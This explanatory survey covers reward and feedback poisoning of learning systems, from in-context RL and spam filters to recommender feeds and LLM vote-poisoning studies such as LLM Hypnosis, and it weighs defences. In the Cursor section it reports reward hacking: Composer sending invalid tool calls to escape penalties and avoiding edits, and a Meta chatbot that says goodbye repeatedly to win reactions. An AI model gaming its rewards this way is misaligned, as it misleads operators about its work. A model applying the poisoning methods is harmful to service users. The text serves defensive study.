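Some agents learn without changing their weights. In *in-context* reinforcement learning, a transformer reads a record of its past choices and rewards and uses it to choose the next action. False rewards in the record can mislead the transformer even after training has ended. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applied adversarial training to this problem by training a transformer on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker that was learning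 to lower the transformer's true reward.

The main test was a bandit with five options and 500 rounds, in which the attacker could alter the reward in a random 40% of rounds. The table gives the average regret, which would be about 167 for choosing at random. Thompson sampling is a common bandit algorithm that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the rewards so far.

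| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against it | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Transformer without it | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the harm from trained attackers, but made performance slightly worse when there was no attack. The two robust algorithms did hardly better than the ordinary versions. The attacks were not the strongest possible, since attackers trained against the robust transformer raised the regret of Thompson sampling to 106.3, more than attackers trained against Thompson sampling itself did. The robust transformer also did worse under random alterations than under a trained attack, which suggests that it partly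 learned to undo the particular patterns in its training.

A stronger test used transformer attackers that could react to the learner's choices. They raised the robust transformer's regret to 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's under the same attack. Training against this kind of attacker lowered its regret to 37.1, but its regret without an attack was then 21.3, more than twice that of Thompson sampling. As with image classifiers and Go programs, training against one kind of attack gave much less protection against another.

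The method also needs many practice tasks in which the best action is known. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced the best action with the second-best in 30% of the training examples, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. That is still about half the regret of the best conventional algorithm in the table. The examples therefore don't have to be perfect, but they must come from a source that the attacker can't alter.

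## Feedback loops in deployed services

Few outsiders can change rewards before they reach a learner, but outsiders can become users of a service, and many services adapt to what users do. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs affect the data that determine its later outputs.

### Where an outsider can enter the loop

In a service that learns, each turn of the loop has five steps:

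1. The service produces an output, such as an answer, a spam verdict or a suggested line of code. An outsider can choose the input that leads to it.
2. A user accepts the output, votes on it, reports it or ignores it. An outsider can respond dishonestly, and from many accounts.
3. The service logs the response together with the output. An outsider normally can't edit the log but may be able to supply a large share of the entries.
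4. Training turns the log into an update of the model. Interfering with this step directly takes an insider or a break-in.
5. The updated model produces new outputs for everyone. An outsider can study them and adjust the next round of false responses.

Some services respond to users by a fixed rule. An attacker can still manipulate their outputs but has to repeat the work each time, whereas poisoning a service that learns from feedback has a lasting effect.

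A feedback loop can also fail without an attacker. Training increases whatever the reward measures, so a model may learn to collect reward without doing its job well. This is called *reward hacking*, and blocking suspicious accounts does not prevent it.

### A trading robot with a fixed rule

In 2007, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other each noticed a weakness in a trading robot owned by the brokerage Timber Hill. Norway's Supreme Court explained how they used it (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). The robot offered to buy and sell the same shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. In some rarely traded shares, it raised both prices after every purchase and lowered them after every sale, however few shares changed hands.

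Suppose the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade. A trader could then proceed in three stages:

1. Buy 1,000 shares at 100 kroner.
2. Make five more purchases of only 10 shares each, at prices that rise from 100.50 to 102.50. The robot now offers to buy at 102.
3. Sell all 1,050 shares back. If the robot takes 350 at a time, it pays 102, then 101.50, then 101.

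The shares cost 105,075 kroner and sell for 106,575, a profit of 1,500. The method works because a purchase of 10 shares moves the price as far as a purchase of 1,000. If the robot had moved its prices by half a krone per 1,000 shares, the five small purchases would have raised its prices by only 0.025 kroner, and the trader would have lost money.

The traders also used the method in reverse, selling first to push the price down. They had to finish within minutes, before anyone else's trades disturbed the pattern. Prosecutors charged one with 42 instances and the other with 30, over about four months. Their gains before fees were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of between 5,000 and 6,000 per instance.

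A district court convicted both men in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but the majority thought punishment would go too far because the traders had acted openly, had little potential to harm the market, and had used a practice that experts said other traders accepted. The majority added that a company might reasonably choose an imperfect program and treat such losses as a cost of automation.

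The dissenting opinion argued that a human trader would soon have noticed that this way of trading kept losing money. The robot could not correct itself, so the false prices kept recurring for months. The stock exchange's surveillance system had raised several alarms by then, and Timber Hill eventually stopped the robot from adjusting its prices in this way. A robot that learned from its losses might have stopped sooner, but other traders could then have tried to use their trades to influence what it learned.

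### A feed that follows recent likes

A rule can also stay fixed while its results depend on a record that outsiders influence. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated a social media feed for an AI agent that manages a person's account. The recommender scores each post p for user u by

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,p)\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{L}} \mathrm{sim}(p,q)\Big)$$

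where sim measures how similar two texts are and 𝓛 holds the last five posts the agent liked. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's profile and 0.70 to the recent likes, which gives it a score of 1.36. An attacker's post has a similarity of only 0.72 to the profile but 0.95 to the recent likes, because the agent has just liked several of the attacker's other posts. It scores 1.40 and ranks higher.

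The attack uses a series of posts that gradually move away from the user's interests, up to a limit. In an idealised theory, if the feed admits ordinary posts with a similarity of at least 0.80, the attacker's last posts still need a similarity of at least 0.59.

The simulation covered 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 of the attacker's posts in five groups. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw 10 posts drawn at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts. The group least related to the profile filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on which of six language models ran the agent.

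The gradual approach may matter less than these results suggest. When Xing and colleagues used only the last group, 40 of the 50 users still saw at least one of its posts. The simulation also removes every post the agent has liked, so well-matched ordinary posts may run out.

This is a laboratory result for one type of recommender. The experiment left out other users, popularity and the age of posts, and the attacker knew the user's profile. Commercial platforms combine several methods and keep the details secret. The effect could also fade quickly, because liking five ordinary posts would replace the whole record.

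### Whether Tay learned

The public evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users is thin, though people often describe it as a learning system that users corrupted. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". After the failure, a spokesperson blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Neither statement establishes that Microsoft updated the model while Tay was online.

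Many of the offensive messages came from a command that made Tay repeat what a user had written. Anyone can exploit such a command without teaching the system anything. Tay also gave offensive answers when no one had used the command, including one that denied the Holocaust. These could have come from learning during the day, from the data Microsoft used before the launch, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. The incident is therefore good evidence that strangers will try to manipulate a public chatbot within hours, but it does little to show that they can retrain one.

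### Filters that retrain on new mail

Learning is better documented for spam filters. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The attack emails contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words and were correctly labeled as spam, so the attacker did not need to falsify any labels. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and diverted legitimate mail.

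A simplified version of the filter's word score shows why a few messages are enough:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the training data hold 5,000 messages of each kind, and "thesis" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. If 100 attack emails containing the word are added, s rises to about 2% while h stays at 1%, and the score rises to 0.66. Most words occur in only a small share of messages, so a hundred attack emails can outweigh all the legitimate messages that contain a given word.

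In tests on archived email, adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 made a spam filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. They would probably turn it off and then see all their spam. Measured in words, the attack was much larger than 1% of the training set. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

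An attacker can also target a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains the words the bid will probably use. An attack with 300 emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and counts the difference in mistakes on 50 other messages. Each dictionary email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam added at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary email without a false alarm. The defence failed against the attack that targets a single future message, because the damage appears only when that message arrives.

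Attackers have also tried to poison a live filter. Bursztein counts at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" reports to Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted the filter to let more mail through, the opposite of the dictionary attack's aim. Bursztein describes these campaigns as attempts and gives no figure for any extra spam that reached users, so they are better evidence that attackers try this method than that it works.

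Retraining can also help the defender. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) let an evader and a detector retrain against each other for four rounds. The detector identified applications from the first 30 packets of encrypted network connections, and the evader tried to disguise one application's traffic as another's.

| Detector | Successful evasion | Detector's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | |
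| Retrained once | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| Retrained twice | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| Retrained three times | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| Retrained four times | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

The detector gained less each time. The laboratory conditions helped both sides. The evader could examine all 30 packets before changing any. When it had to act on each packet as it arrived, it succeeded only 33.2% of the time, even against a detector that did not retrain. The detector received the correct labels for disguised connections, which a real operator might not have.

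Having the detector examine more packets worked better than four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets instead of 30, evasion fell to 26.1% and performance on ordinary traffic hardly changed, although the decision came later.

### Products that learn from their users

Some AI products now complete the whole loop several times a day. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

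$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Releasing a new version and collecting responses to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and his co-authors report that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many fake responses an attack would need. Suppose honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. Fake users who always accept it would have to supply one response in six to raise the average to 25%. An attacker could not realistically do that for a common type of suggestion. But if honest users see a suggestion for some obscure software library only 500 times in a training round, 100 fake acceptances are enough. Cursor's real reward is more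 complicated, so this calculation shows only why rare topics are easier targets.

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, on user responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They describe two cases of reward hacking, neither involving an attacker.

In one case, the training process discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. Trying the task has an expected reward of −0.6, while sending an invalid command earns 0. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those commands as negative examples.

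In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want to get work done. That seems right for failures that users notice, but users may accept insecure code that runs correctly.

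In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a much rarer signal, the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people give to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained one model to predict these reactions, then trained chatbots to score well on predicted reactions, helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

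| Weight on "love" | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was only 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. People often react with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

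Rare signals may also be easier to poison. Han and colleagues raised the share of loved messages from 0.1% to 10% of the training data to get enough positive examples. If the sampling treated fake and genuine reactions alike, a thousand fake ones would count for as much as the genuine reactions to a million messages. They did not test such an attack. They kept adversarial examples in the data after a filter had helped only slightly, and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

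### One user who votes for false answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one dishonest user could change what a language model states as fact. They simulated a user who gets the model to answer falsely some of the time, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. In the main experiments, these votes made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary feedback. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

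The researchers also tested a *privileged* attacker, who can write training examples directly, whereas the *unprivileged* attacker can only send prompts and vote. The table shows how often the model gave the false or insecure answer after training.

| Attacker and content | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged, invented animal | 97% | 93% |
| Unprivileged, invented animal | 51% to 65% | Little effect |
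| Unprivileged, false financial news | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Unprivileged, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger because they supply the false answer, so training only has to make it slightly more likely than the alternative. When the model had to answer in its own words, unprivileged votes had little effect on its factual claims. In a preliminary test with 5,000 dishonest votes in a set of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack produced insecure code more easily, probably because the model could already write both the secure and insecure versions of the program, and training only had to make the insecure one more likely.

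The attack still worked when most votes were honest. With 100 dishonest examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the dishonest votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. They did not test the same attack on a service with a million votes, which would dilute it a hundred times more.

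The researchers also tried a second training method and described its results as comparable, but the reported rates were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended questions. The danger therefore seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its model. All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. The researchers did not attack a commercial service, which may have safeguards that the simulation lacked.

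### Controls on feedback and their costs

An operator can limit how much each contributor affects training. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each additional report from the same person. With a cap of five votes, the 200 dishonest votes in the main language-model experiment would require 40 accounts. Like a rate limit, the cap mainly makes an attack take more work. It also discards useful information from careful people who report a lot of spam. For a filter like SpamBayes, the operator would have to limit words as well as messages, since a single attack email can contain a whole dictionary.

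Another control is a fixed test set that every new version must pass before release. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset and suggests filling it with known attacks and normal content. Cursor also tests each version of Composer before releasing it. Such tests catch broad damage like that of the dictionary attack but can easily miss a narrow change. In the privileged attack with the invented animal, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. If an attack affects one question in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has only a 1% chance of including an affected question. The operator therefore has to guess which topics an attacker might choose and keep the test up to date.

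In a *shadow deployment*, or dark launch, a new model processes real traffic alongside the old one, but users receive only the old model's outputs. Engineers compare the two sets of outputs, which can reveal changes that a test set misses. However, this comparison can miss a slow attack. Suppose an alarm goes off when 2% of outputs change, and an attacker shifts a further 1% with each update. With an update every five hours, a tenth of all outputs could change in about two days without an alarm. Also comparing each new version with one from several weeks ago would catch this, but it would flag many intended improvements too.

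Attackers can't adjust their reports as quickly if they have to wait to see the effect, which is why Bursztein advises giving feedback as late as possible. Waiting before training on reports also gives the operator time to find coordinated accounts, but it makes a spam filter slower to adapt to new spam. Delay would also weaken Composer's training method, which works best when the responses come from users of the current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

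Reports should not lead directly to penalties either. If a service suspends any account after 100 complaints, someone with 100 fake accounts can get a competitor suspended. The attacker only has to discover the rule, as the traders who exploited Timber Hill's robot did. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google against a competitor, and a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. Some attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's posts, either to hide their own or to get those people punished. Bursztein therefore advises operators to check whether reports are genuine and to combine them with other evidence before acting. One drawback is that people with genuine complaints have to wait longer for the service to remove abuse.
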